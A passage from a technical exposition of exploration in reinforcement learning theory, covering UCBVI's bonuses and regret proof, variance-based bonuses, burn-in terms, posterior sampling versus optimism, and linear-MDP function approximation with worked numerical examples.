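The size of the bonus matters a great deal in practice. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) reduced the constant in the simple bonus from 7 to 2, which gives $2HL/\sqrt N$ with $L=\ln(5HSAT/\delta)$. This bonus is for environments that behave the same way at every step, so the learner can pool its counts across steps. With 100 states, 10 actions, a horizon of 50, a million episodes and $\delta=0.05$, $L$ is about 33 and the bonus is about $3{,}300/\sqrt N$. Until the learner has tried an action about 4,400 times, the bonus alone exceeds the cap of 50, so the data on that action have no effect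 on its estimate at the start of an episode. With the original constant, the data have no effect until the learner has tried the action more than 40,000 times.

### Why the losses add up to a square root

The regret proof compares what the learner expects from an episode with what its policy really earns.

The proof begins by showing that, with high probability, no estimate is below the true best value. No reward remains after the last step, so the estimate there is exact. Suppose the estimates for step $h+1$ are at least the true best values. The learner averages them using estimated probabilities, which may be wrong. An average of $N$ numbers between 0 and $H$ differs from its mean by about $H/\sqrt N$, and the bonus covers that error. The estimates for step $h$ are therefore also at least the true best values, and the same argument applies to each earlier step.

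It follows that the loss in an episode is at most the difference between the learner's estimate and the value of the policy it played:

$$V_1^\star-V_1^{\pi_k}\ \le\ V_1^{k}-V_1^{\pi_k}.$$

Here $V^k$ is the estimate before episode $k$. The left side involves the best policy, which the learner doesn't know, but both terms on the right refer to the same actions, so we can follow the difference between them along the path of the episode. At each step, this difference consists of the bonus, the error in the estimated average, a random fluctuation, and the difference at the next step. The bonus is at least as large as the main part of the error, and the fluctuations largely cancel over many episodes. Apart from smaller terms, the loss in an episode is at most twice the sum of the bonuses along its path.

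A learner can thus do badly only where its bonuses are still large, and each visit there makes them smaller. If it visits a combination of step, state and action $N$ times, the bonuses it meets there shrink as $1,\ 1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt3$ and so on, and

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac1{\sqrt n}\ \le\ 2\sqrt N .$$

The sum is 18.6 for 100 visits and 198.5 for 10,000 visits, so a hundredfold increase in visits raises it only about tenfold.

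There are $SAH$ combinations, and $K$ episodes make $KH$ visits. The sum of the square roots is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and then it is $\sqrt{SAH\cdot KH}$. Each bonus also has a factor of $H$, so the total is of order

$$H\sqrt{SAH\cdot KH}=\sqrt{SAH^4K}.$$

This bound has the optimal dependence on $S$, $A$ and $K$. It avoids the extra $\sqrt S$ in UCRL2's guarantee because the proof bounds the error in one average value rather than in each of the $S$ transition probabilities. But it is a factor of $\sqrt H$ above the lower bound of $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$.

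### How variance saves a factor of the horizon

The simple bonus is set as if every step could change the total reward over the rest of the episode by the full $H$, but no environment can have steps that are all so decisive. If one transition in a 50-step episode decides whether the total reward is 50 or 0, the other 49 steps can't decide it again. Alternatively, each step may change the total by only one point.

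The law of total variance makes this exact. If an agent follows a fixed policy $\pi$ from a given state, then

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{Var}\big(V^\pi_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h\big)\right]=\mathrm{Var}(\text{total reward})\ \le\ H^2 .$$

The total reward differs from its expected value by the sum of the surprises at each step. Each surprise has mean zero whatever happened before, so their variances add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most $H^2$. Bounding each step's variance by $H^2$ separately would give $H^3$. For a horizon of 50, that is 125,000 instead of 2,500.

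To use this, Azar and colleagues made the bonus depend on how much the value of the next state varies. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it becomes

$$b_h(s,a)\approx\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V_{h+1})}{N_h(s,a)}}+\frac{H}{N_h(s,a)} .$$

An action that always leads to equally good states gets only the second term, which shrinks much faster. When we add up the bonuses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the counts from the variances:

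$$\sum\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{N}}\ \le\ \sqrt{\sum\frac1N}\cdot\sqrt{\sum\mathrm{Var}} .$$

For each combination, $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows as a logarithm, so the first sum on the right is about $SAH$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The variances add up to at most about $H^2$ per episode, or $KH^2$ over all $K$ episodes. Multiplying the two sums and taking the square root gives $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, which matches the floor. For a horizon of 50, the improvement is a factor of about 7 in regret and 50 in episodes.

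The learner doesn't know the true values, so it computes the variance from its own optimistic estimates. Raising the estimate for a poor state brings it closer to the others, which can make the variance, and therefore the bonus, too small. Azar and colleagues added a third term to the bonus to prevent this. A later algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP), doesn't need that term. It makes the remaining constants large enough that raising the value of a next state never lowers the estimate for the action that leads there. The word "monotonic" refers to this property.

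Optimism also works without a table of transition probabilities. Q-learning gets stuck at zero in the lock, but if its estimates start at $H$ and each update includes a bonus, the number of episodes it needs is only polynomial in $H$. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, the version with variance-based bonuses has regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ over $T$ steps. This is $\sqrt{SAH^4K}$ over $K$ episodes, again a factor of $\sqrt H$ above the lower bound. Its advantage over UCBVI is that it uses less memory. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, it stores about 50,000 estimates, whereas UCBVI stores up to 5 million probabilities.

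### Burn-in

UCBVI's full guarantee has a second term. In an environment whose probabilities may change at each step, its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^3,$$

leaving out logarithms. The second term doesn't grow with $K$, so eventually it becomes negligible. But that happens only after about $S^3AH^3$ episodes, which is the algorithm's burn-in. For $S=100$, $A=10$ and $H=50$, it comes to $1.25\times10^{12}$ episodes. For the first 250 million episodes, the bound is larger than $HK$, the most that any learner could lose, so it guarantees nothing.

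Zhang and colleagues convert UCBVI's guarantee into a sample complexity of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2+S^2AH^3/\varepsilon$ episodes. In the same environment, with an error of 2.5 out of 50, the first term is the 20 million episodes of the worst-case formula and the second is 5 billion. The second term dominates unless $\varepsilon$ is below $1/S$, which here means an error of 0.01 out of 50, far more precision than most uses need.

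The extra term arises because the learner multiplies estimated probabilities by estimated values, and both come from the same past episodes, so their errors may be related. Azar and colleagues' proof replaces the estimated values with the true ones, which are fixed and so don't depend on the data, and then accounts for the difference between the two. That difference could be correlated with the errors in all $S$ next-state probabilities at once, and allowing for this introduces a factor of $S$. The difference vanishes as the estimates approach the truth, so the problem affects only the early episodes.

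For several years, new algorithms only reduced the burn-in. The table compares UCBVI with EULER, UCB-Advantage, UCBMQ and two versions of MVP. The burn-in figures come from Zhang and colleagues and omit logarithmic factors. The last column, from *Closing the Log Gap*, gives the power of $\log K$ that multiplies $SAH^3K$ under the square root.

| Algorithm | Burn-in in episodes | For $S=100$, $A=10$, $H=50$ | Power of $\log K$ |
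|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (2017) | $S^3AH^3$ | $1.25\times10^{12}$ | 2 |
| EULER (2019) | $S^2AH^3(\sqrt S+\sqrt H)$ | $2\times10^{11}$ | 6 |
| UCB-Advantage (2020) | $S^6A^4H^{27}$ | $7\times10^{61}$ | 1 (3 in a smaller term) |
| UCBMQ (2021) | $SAH^5$ | $3\times10^{11}$ | 3 |
| MVP (2021) | $S^3AH$ | $5\times10^{8}$ | 2 |
| MVP (2024 version) | none | none | 5 |

All six match the lower bound as $K$ goes to infinity, up to logarithmic factors. The $10^{62}$ episodes for UCB-Advantage show that such a match can be of little use for any amount of data someone might collect.

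### How Zhang and colleagues removed it

The 2024 version of MVP differs from UCBVI mainly in how often it updates. It refreshes the estimate for a combination of step, state and action only when the number of visits reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It then recomputes the whole plan and keeps the resulting policy until another count reaches a power of two. Each new estimate uses only the visits since the previous refresh, so the algorithm discards roughly the older half of its data.

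Updating less often and discarding data makes the proof possible, though it would normally make a learner worse. The estimated probabilities at step $h$ come from transitions at step $h$, and the estimated values for step $h+1$ come from transitions at later steps. If all the visit counts were fixed in advance, the two would be independent, and standard arguments about averages would apply. Since the counts depend on the data, the proof has to cover every way they could have developed. When the learner updates after each episode, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with $K$, and covering them all makes the bound too loose. With doubling, each combination is updated at most about $\log_2K$ times, which leaves far fewer possibilities.

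The result is a regret of at most a constant times

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{SAH^3K\,\log^5\frac{SAHK}{\delta}},\ HK\right\}$$

for every $K\ge1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Rare updates are also useful where changing the policy is expensive. In a billion episodes of the example, MVP changes its policy at most 1.5 million times, or less than once every 600 episodes on average.

Chen and colleagues point out that this is the only standard online setting in which anyone has removed the burn-in so far. The problem is still open for environments whose probabilities stay the same at every step, such as RiverSwim. It is also unclear whether UCBVI needs its burn-in. Nobody has proved a lower bound for that algorithm, so the trillion episodes may be a result of the proof rather than of how the algorithm behaves.

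### What the logarithms and constants hide

MVP's regret bound includes the fifth power of a logarithm, which can be very large. When $K$ is 20 million and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is about 31 and its fifth power is about 27 million. Because this factor is under a square root, it multiplies the bound by about 5,000. With the unstated constant set to 1, the bound falls below $HK$ only after about 8 trillion episodes, which is later than UCBVI's burn-in calculated without logarithms.

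UCBVI's bound looks no better once we include all its constants and terms. Drago and colleagues give explicit constants for environments that stay the same at every step. In the example, even their improved bound falls below $HK$ only after about 20 trillion episodes, mostly because the term that doesn't grow with $K$ contains a factor of 616 and a squared logarithm.

Zhang and colleagues improved the scaling. If the number of states doubles, UCBVI's burn-in grows eightfold, while the point at which MVP's bound becomes useful roughly doubles.

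At least one logarithm comes from optimism itself. The bonus must include a factor of about $\sqrt{\log(K/\delta)}$ to keep all estimates above the true values in all $K$ episodes, and this factor remains when the bonuses are summed. *Closing the Log Gap* removes it for large $K$ with an algorithm that lets some estimates fall below the true values.

Drago and colleagues also tested the algorithms in random environments with three states, three actions and horizons of 5 and 10, pooling MVP's counts across steps to make the comparison fair. The regret of MVP and of UCBVI with the simple bonus began to grow more slowly than the number of episodes only in runs of a million episodes. UCBVI with variance-based bonuses did much better in every setting. One likely reason is that the main term of its bonus has the logarithm under the square root, while the simple bonus has it outside. In a RiverSwim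 with five states and a horizon of 10, MVP's regret was still growing in proportion to the number of episodes when the runs ended.

So the algorithm with the best worst-case guarantee did worse than an older one. These environments are too small to test the burn-in, though. With three states, a horizon of 10 and probabilities that stay the same at every step, UCBVI's burn-in is only about 8,000 episodes before constants and logarithms, and the runs lasted at least 100,000. The experiments mainly measure how much large bonuses increase regret. Drago and colleagues reduced the main term of UCBVI's variance-based bonus by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and tightened the other terms, and regret in RiverSwim fell by a factor of 1.87.

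## Where optimism spends more than it has to

In the hardest environments, optimism matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but it also has inefficiencies. Some come from bonuses that are larger than necessary, and a better bonus formula reduces these. Others arise because an optimistic learner only goes where it might find reward, and no bonus formula removes them.

### A logarithm that never shrinks

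UCBVI multiplies each bonus by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log K}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes, to keep its estimates above the true values. The factor is the same whether the learner has tried an action ten times or ten million times. For 20 million episodes it is about 4, and it also multiplies the regret bound.

*Closing the Log Gap* argues that a sharper proof could not remove this loss. Its evidence is a lower bound that Kalvit and Zeevi proved in 2021 for the bandit version of the rule. The paper proves no such bound for environments with many states.

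The remedy also comes from bandits. In 2009, Audibert and Bubeck published a rule called MOSS, in which the logarithm shrinks as the learner pulls an arm more often. MORE-UCBVI, the algorithm in *Closing the Log Gap*, applies this idea to whole environments. Leaving out constants and a second term, its bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}\,\max\Big\{1,\ \log\frac{B}{n\,v}\Big\}},\qquad B=\frac{HK}{SA},$$

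where $n$ counts the visits to a combination of step, state and action, and $v$ is an estimate of how much the value of the next state varies. With 100 states, 10 actions, a horizon of 50 and 20 million episodes, $B$ is one million. If $v=1$, the logarithm is 9.2 after 100 visits and 4.6 after 10,000, and it stays at 1 from about 370,000 visits on. A fixed $\log K$ would be 16.8 throughout.

With these smaller bonuses, some estimates fall below the true values. This would break the usual proof, which works backwards through the episode and requires every estimate for the next step to be at least the true value. The new proof tracks how a shortfall spreads from step to step. The shortfall grows by a factor of at most $1+1/(4H)$ per step, or less than 1.3 over a whole episode. The proof also weights each shortfall by how often the best policy visits that state and action. It therefore needs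 to bound only the average shortfall for each state and action, which avoids the logarithm that a simultaneous guarantee for all of them would add.

The choice of $B$ balances two losses. The total loss from overestimates is about $HSA\sqrt B$, which grows with $B$, and the loss from underestimates is about $H^2K/\sqrt B$, which shrinks as $B$ grows. The two are equal at $B=HK/(SA)$, where each is $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$.

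Lee and Oh had already replaced strict optimism with what they called quasi-optimism in their 2025 algorithm EQO. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK\,\log(HSA)\log K}$. In the example, the logarithms multiply the lower bound by about 13 for EQO, 17 for UCBVI and 1 for MORE-UCBVI, and the differences widen as $K$ grows.

None of this makes MORE-UCBVI a practical algorithm yet. Its expected regret is at most of order

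$$\sqrt{H^3SAK}+H^3S^2A(\log K)^2,$$

so its burn-in is as long as UCBVI's, over a trillion episodes in the example. The second term of its bonus also has a constant of 4,096. In a run of a million episodes, that term alone would exceed the cap of 50 until the learner had tried an action about 1.5 billion times, so the learner would learn nothing. The paper makes no attempt to optimise the constants and expects that much smaller ones would work.

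Optimism may also be inefficient on easier problems. In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) cite MOSS as an algorithm that is optimal in the worst case but far from optimal on particular bandits.

*Closing the Log Gap* also turns its regret bound into a sample complexity, using a standard technique that avoids the factor of $1/\delta^2$ in the simplest conversion. The learner runs MORE-UCBVI until a randomly chosen policy is good with a fixed probability, repeats this about $\log(1/\delta)$ times, tests the resulting policies and keeps the best. The total matches the lower bound up to a constant, including its $\log(1/\delta)$, but only when $\varepsilon$ is very small, below about 0.00007 out of 50 in the example.

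### Optimism about everything at once

Smaller bonuses help less if the learner assumes that all its estimates are too low at once. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, show the problem in an environment with only one action. Each episode takes the agent from a start state to one of many other states at random. Half of these give a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, so the start state has a value of 0.5.

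Suppose there are 100 such states and the agent has played 10,000 episodes. A plain average of the rewards is accurate to about 0.01. UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm that keeps a range of plausible values for every quantity, has visited each state about 100 times, and its range for each reward extends about 0.1 above the average. It sets all 100 rewards to the top of their ranges, so its estimate of the start state's value is about 0.1 too high, or ten times the real uncertainty.

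Errors in 100 separate estimates are very unlikely to all point the same way. The plausible combinations of errors form something like a ball, while a separate range for each estimate gives a box around that ball. The optimistic learner always picks a corner of the box, which in 100 dimensions is $\sqrt{100}=10$ times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. The same happens over an episode if the learner assumes the best case at each step.

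Osband and Van Roy recommend posterior sampling, which Strens proposed in 2000 based on a bandit method that Thompson published in 1933. The learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible environments, and repeats four steps.

1. Draw one environment at random from the current distribution.
2. Compute the best policy for that environment.
3. Play this policy for a whole episode.
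4. Update the distribution with the new data.

When the learner draws an environment from its beliefs, some of the 100 rewards are too high and others too low, so the errors mostly cancel. The learner still explores, because it is very uncertain about a rarely tried action and some draws make that action look best.

Posterior sampling draws an environment from the learner's posterior, so given the data so far, the drawn environment has the same distribution as the true one. Its optimal value therefore equals the true optimal value on average, whereas an optimistic estimate is nearly always too high. Osband and Van Roy use this to show that the regret bound for posterior sampling is at most about twice that of any optimistic algorithm with a proof of the usual form. They also prove a bound of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$ over $T$ steps, compared with $HS\sqrt{AT}$ for UCRL2, and conjecture that the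 true order is $\sqrt{HSAT}$. These bounds apply to regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior, so a learner could still do much worse in a particular environment.

Their main experiment tests the algorithms on a chain of $N$ states with $N$ steps per episode, an environment far from typical of the prior. Only the policy that always goes right has a positive expected reward. They ran chains of up to 100 states with ten random seeds and up to ten million episodes, and recorded how many episodes it took for the average loss per episode to fall to 0.1. Under the three regret formulas, this number should grow as $N^5$, $N^4$ and $N^3$. It grew almost exactly as $N^5$ for UCRL2 and as $N^3$ for posterior sampling, so a chain five times as long takes UCRL2 about 3,100 times as many episodes and posterior sampling about 125 times as many.

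A third algorithm helps to explain the difference. It adds independent random noise to the value of each action at each step instead of drawing a whole environment, which avoids the box over states but not the one over steps. Its learning time grew as $N^4$, between those of the other two algorithms.

Osband and Van Roy also shrank the algorithms' confidence ranges to as little as a hundredth of their size. This sometimes sped up learning, but the growth with $N$ stayed the same, and with the narrowest ranges some runs never found the right policy. So the size of the bonuses can't explain all of UCRL2's disadvantage. Making posterior sampling more optimistic, by drawing several environments and using the highest value for each action, took more computation and brought almost no improvement.

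A comparison with UCRL2 does not fully support the claim in the paper's title. Osband and Van Roy expected someone to find an optimistic algorithm that needed equally few samples, but they doubted that a computer could run it in reasonable time, because finding the most favourable point in a ball-like region can be extremely hard in a related bandit problem. UCBVI, which appeared in the same year, avoids that calculation. It has the better dependence on $S$, and several later optimistic algorithms do as well in the worst case. Osband and Van Roy's experiments did not include UCBVI.

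But an algorithm that matches the worst-case bound can still be more optimistic than necessary on some problems. If the rewards are unknown, a learner that adds a separate bonus in each of the 100 states still overestimates the start state's value by about 0.1. Posterior sampling has not removed the need for optimism. OPSRL, a version of posterior sampling that *Closing the Log Gap* lists as nearly minimax, adds optimism back.

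### Rewarding paths and informative ones

A learner that only needs a good policy at the end should sometimes choose actions it already knows to be bad. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2022), in *Beyond No Regret*, prove this with a two-step environment. The good first action gives a reward of 1 and usually leads to a common state, but with probability $p$ it leads to a rare one. The bad first action gives no reward and always leads to the rare state. In either state, the agent then chooses between two actions, one of which is slightly more likely to give a reward of 1.

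Suppose $p$ is 0.001 and the two actions in the rare state differ by $\Delta=0.1$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner must visit that state about $1/\Delta^2=100$ times to tell them apart. A learner that explores directly gets those visits by taking the bad first action 100 times, but one that keeps its regret low almost always takes the good first action, so it needs about $1/(p\Delta^2)=100{,}000$ episodes.

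The figure of 100,000 assumes that the learner almost never takes the bad action, which is more than a regret bound of $\sqrt K$ requires. Over 10,000 episodes, such a bound allows a total regret of 100, enough for 100 deliberate visits to the rare state. Under this weaker condition, the theorem gives only about 10,000 episodes for a difference of 0.1. The full factor of $1/p$ applies when the difference is about 0.03 or less.

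Learning the best action in the rare state takes many episodes but barely improves the policy. A wrong choice there loses 0.1, and a good policy reaches that state once in a thousand episodes, so the average loss is 0.0001 per episode. If we accept an error of 0.01, the learner can ignore the rare state.

More generally, a single rare state matters only if $p\Delta>\varepsilon$, and then

$$\frac{1}{p\Delta^2}<\frac{1}{\varepsilon\Delta}.$$

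For an error of 0.01 and a difference of 0.1, this is at most 1,000 episodes, compared with 100 for direct exploration, so the waste falls from a thousandfold to at most tenfold.

Optimism can waste more episodes when there are many rare states. In a second example by Wagenmaker and colleagues, the best first action leads to one of $S$ states with probabilities of about $1/2$, $1/4$, $1/8$ and so on, while other actions lead to each state directly but give no reward. When the allowed error $\varepsilon$ is small, a low-regret learner needs at least on the order of $S/\varepsilon$ episodes. A direct explorer needs a number polynomial in $S$ that doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so its advantage grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

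Rare states also matter more if they become common after training. The usual guarantee weights each state by how often the agent reaches it in the training environment, so a policy can meet the guarantee and still choose badly in an emergency that almost never came up in training.

To measure how many episodes a direct explorer needs, Wagenmaker and colleagues define a quantity that depends on the particular environment. When every state has a single best action at each step, it is

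$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \min_{\pi}\ \max_{s,a}\ \Big[\Delta_h(s,a)^2\; q_h^\pi(s,a)\Big]^{-1}.$$

Here $q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that an exploration policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $\Delta_h(s,a)$ is how much worse that action is than the best one. The maximum is over all actions that are not best. The learner chooses the exploration policy that needs the fewest episodes for the hardest comparison. In the two-step environment, a policy that takes each first action half the time visits both states often, and the factor of $1/p$ disappears.

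Their algorithm, MOCA, comes within a factor of about $H^2$ of this quantity, apart from logarithms and lower-order terms. It works backwards from the last step and treats each state as a bandit problem. To reach the states it still has to investigate, it runs an optimistic algorithm, EULER, on an artificial reward of 1 for visiting them and 0 for everything else. Optimism is therefore still useful for reaching a chosen state, but applying it to the task's own reward wastes samples.

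MOCA needs less precision in states that are hard to reach. If no policy reaches a state with probability above $W$, an error of about $\varepsilon/W$ is acceptable there. Achieving that precision takes on the order of $AW/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so the hardest states to reach do not require the most episodes. But MOCA's worst-case guarantee is $H^2$ times the lower bound, which is a factor of 2,500 for a horizon of 50. An optimistic algorithm may be the better choice when the environment is hard throughout.

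In *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022) defend optimism for one class of environments. They analyse BPI-UCRL, which chooses actions much as UCBVI does but also keeps a lower bound on each value. It stops when the upper and lower bounds for the start state differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and returns the policy that looks best according to the lower bounds.

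Their bound on the number of episodes includes $1/p_{\min}$ for each combination of step, state and action, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability with which any policy visits it. In the two-step environment, this factor is again 1,000. If every action has only one possible outcome, each policy either always reaches a state at a given step or never does, so $p_{\min}$ is 1 and the factor disappears.

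In such environments, a version of BPI-UCRL that assumes deterministic outcomes needs a number of episodes within a factor of $H^3$ of the lower bound for the particular environment. Tirinzoni and colleagues call this near-optimal, but for a horizon of 50 the factor is 125,000. The result is therefore better evidence of how the number of episodes depends on the differences between actions than of the number itself. For environments with random outcomes, they accept Wagenmaker and colleagues' objection and conjecture that no optimistic rule can avoid the factor $1/p_{\min}$ in general.

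### A bad action worth taking

Avoiding a bad action can be a mistake even when the only goal is to collect reward. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove this for linear bandits. Each action, or arm, has known numerical features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner doesn't know the weights, which are the same for all arms, so each pull also gives information about other arms.

Their example has three arms and two features. In the version below, the true weights are 1 and 0, and the noise has variance 1.

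| Arm | Features | Mean reward | Loss per pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (0.999, 0.004) | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Arm 3 would be best if the second weight were above 0.25, so the learner has to rule that out. One pull of arm 2 measures the second weight directly. Arm 3 multiplies this weight by 0.004, so getting the same information takes $1/0.004^2=62{,}500$ pulls of arm 3. Those pulls lose 62.5 in reward, while the pull of arm 2 loses 1.

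Over a very long run of $n$ rounds, the reliable plan with the smallest loss pulls arm 2 about $32\ln n$ times. An optimistic learner with standard confidence ranges stops pulling arm 2 after about $8\ln n$ pulls at most, because by then the arm's highest plausible value is below 1. The learner has to get the rest of the information from arm 3, which loses about $1{,}500\ln n$. If we move arm 3 closer to arm 1 along the same line, the ratio of the learner's loss to the plan's can become as large as we like.

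Smaller bonuses would make this worse, since the learner would abandon arm 2 even sooner. Posterior sampling fails in the same way, because after a number of pulls proportional to $\ln n$, it almost never draws weights for which arm 2 is best.

The theorem describes the limit as the number of rounds goes to infinity, and this example approaches that limit slowly. In 100,000 rounds, the optimistic learner loses about 92 on arm 2 and at most another 100 on arm 3, even if it plays arm 3 in every remaining round. The plan with $32\ln n$ pulls loses about 368. The optimistic learner does better because confusing two nearly equal arms loses so little reward. The loss of $1{,}500\ln n$ applies only to runs longer than about 26 million rounds, since the learner can't pull arm 3 often enough to lose that much in a shorter run.

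Lattimore and Szepesvári give a strategy with the best possible long-run regret. It first pulls a set of arms that together cover all the features, a few times each. From the estimated means, it calculates how often to pull each arm to identify the best one with the least regret, and it switches to ordinary optimism if later data contradict the estimates. They call the strategy "extraordinarily naive" and suggest that ideas from information theory might lead to a practical method.

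Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy proposed in 2014, is the best-known method of this kind. In each round, it picks the action, or random mixture of actions, with the lowest ratio of squared expected loss in reward to expected information about which action is best. A mixture that usually plays arm 1 and occasionally arm 2 can have a low ratio, even though arm 2 cannot be the best. The method has to estimate the information each action gives, which generally takes more computation than adding a bonus.

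### What every learner pays

Part of the cost of an optimistic algorithm is the cost of certainty, which no other method avoids. Tirinzoni and colleagues construct an environment with many equally good actions, where a learner soon plays well. The number of episodes before its average loss is small enough for the usual conversion to a PAC guarantee grows only with the logarithm of $S$ and $A$. Yet any algorithm that meets the guarantee in all environments needs at least

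$$\frac{SA\log(1/4\delta)}{16\,\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes on average in this one. With 1,000 states, 100 actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about a million. As in the environment made of coins, the learner may have a good policy long before it can be sure of it.

This limits the conversion from regret to sample complexity. The learner can use a worst-case bound to calculate in advance when to stop, but it can't use a smaller bound that depends on the differences between actions, because it doesn't know those differences.

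After the burn-in, the number of episodes an optimistic learner needs exceeds the worst-case number by at most logarithmic factors. Optimism can therefore use a thousand times more episodes than necessary only where a better-directed learner needs less than about a thousandth of the worst-case number. The two-step environment easily meets this condition. For an error of 0.0001, the worst-case formula gives 4.8 billion episodes, while the low-regret learner needs about 100,000 and the direct explorer about 100.

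## Environments with too many states to count

Every count so far grows with the number of states $S$, which makes it useless when the states are images or texts. There are $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$, possible black-and-white images of only 20 by 20 pixels. With that many states, the worst-case formula $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ gives more episodes than anyone could ever run, and better exploration would not help because the formula is also a lower bound. The learner will hardly ever see the same image twice, so it can succeed only if it can use experience in one state to learn about others, which requires an assumption about how the states are related.

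With function approximation, the learner replaces its table of values with a formula. In the simplest version, $d$ numbers called features describe each pair of state and action, and the learner estimates the pair's value as a weighted sum of them. The learner needs these features in advance, for example from a pretrained network. Theorists want to know when the number of samples needed can depend on $d$ instead of the number of states $S$.

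### Linear MDPs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, show that it can in a linear MDP. There, both the transition probabilities and the rewards are weighted sums of the features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$:

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_{h,i}(s'),\qquad r_h(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\theta_{h,i}.$$

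The learner knows the features but not $\mu$ or $\theta$. The definition is easiest to understand when the features are nonnegative and sum to 1. Each $\mu_{h,i}$ can then be a distribution over next states, and every action's next-state distribution is a mixture of these $d$ distributions in known proportions. For example, an action with features $(0.7, 0.3)$ draws its next state from the first distribution with probability 0.7 and from the second with probability 0.3. Taking any other action that mixes the same two distributions, in any state, gives information about this one. An ordinary table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair, so $d=SA$.

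The distributions may cover infinitely many states, so the learner can't hope to learn them in full. As in a table, though, the average value of the next state is enough, and

$$\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\Big[\sum_{s'}\mu_{h,i}(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

The bracketed term is a single number for each feature, so for any function $V$, $d$ numbers per step are enough to compute this average for every state and action.

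Jin and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-UCB, is essentially UCBVI with a regression in place of the table. It plans backwards through the episode and does the following at each step.

1. For every past transition at this step, it computes a target, which is the reward plus the highest current estimate in the state that followed.
2. It fits the weights by least squares, so that the weighted sums of features come close to the targets.
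3. It adds a bonus of $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ and caps the result at $H$. The matrix $\Lambda$ is the identity plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over past transitions.

The quantity $1/(\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi)$ acts as an effective number of visits. In a table it equals $N+1$, so the bonus shrinks as the usual $1/\sqrt N$. With general features it can be large even for an action the learner has never tried. Suppose the learner has 100 samples with features $(1,0)$ and 100 with $(0,1)$. An untried action with features $(0.5,0.5)$ then has an effective count of 202. If the learner has no samples with $(0,1)$, the count is only about 4 and the bonus stays large.

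Ignoring logarithms, the regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes at most on the order of $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. (Jin and colleagues give one factor of $H$ fewer, which does not follow from their regret bound.) For $d=10$, a horizon of 50 and an error of 2.5, this is a billion episodes. The tabular formula gives 20 million for 100 states and 10 actions, so the tabular method is the better choice for an environment that small. The two formulas give the same number at 5,000 states. With $10^{120}$ states, the tabular formula gives about $10^{125}$ episodes, while the linear one still gives a billion.

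The bound is looser than it has to be. As with UCBVI, the estimated values depend on the same data as the rest of the calculation, and here the proof covers every value function the algorithm might produce. The bonus in each function depends on a $d\times d$ matrix, which makes the class of functions large and increases the bound on the number of episodes by a factor of $d$. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The original proof had an error in how it built the optimistic values, which Hu and colleagues repaired with a method from He and colleagues. In this method, the learner updates its value function only rarely, much as MVP does in the tabular case.

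A more serious problem is that real environments aren't exactly linear. If the transition probabilities and rewards differ from a linear model by at most $\zeta$, Jin and colleagues' bound grows by about $\zeta dH^2$ per episode. In the example that is $25{,}000\,\zeta$, so limiting the extra loss to 2.5 would require the probabilities to be linear to within about 0.0001. The algorithm may work with larger deviations than the proof allows, but Jin and colleagues write that the requirement "could be strong in practice".

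### When only the best values are linear

A weaker assumption puts no condition on the transitions and requires only that the values of the best policy be linear in the features. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that in the worst case the number of samples then grows exponentially in $d$ or in $H$, whichever gives the smaller number. An ordinary linear regression with the same number of unknown weights, $d$, needs only about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and whether reinforcement learning could do something similar had been a major open problem.

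A simpler construction comes from Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*. It relies on a fact about high-dimensional space. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but exponentially many can be nearly so. Wang and colleagues take a large set of such directions, any two of which have an inner product between $-1/6$ and $1/6$. Each direction labels one state and one action, and one of the actions is secretly the best. Leaving out some special cases, the rules are these:

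- The secret action pays between 1/6 and 1/2 and ends the game.
- Any other action $b$ leads to state $b$ with a probability $p$ between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise ends the game. It costs $p/3$.

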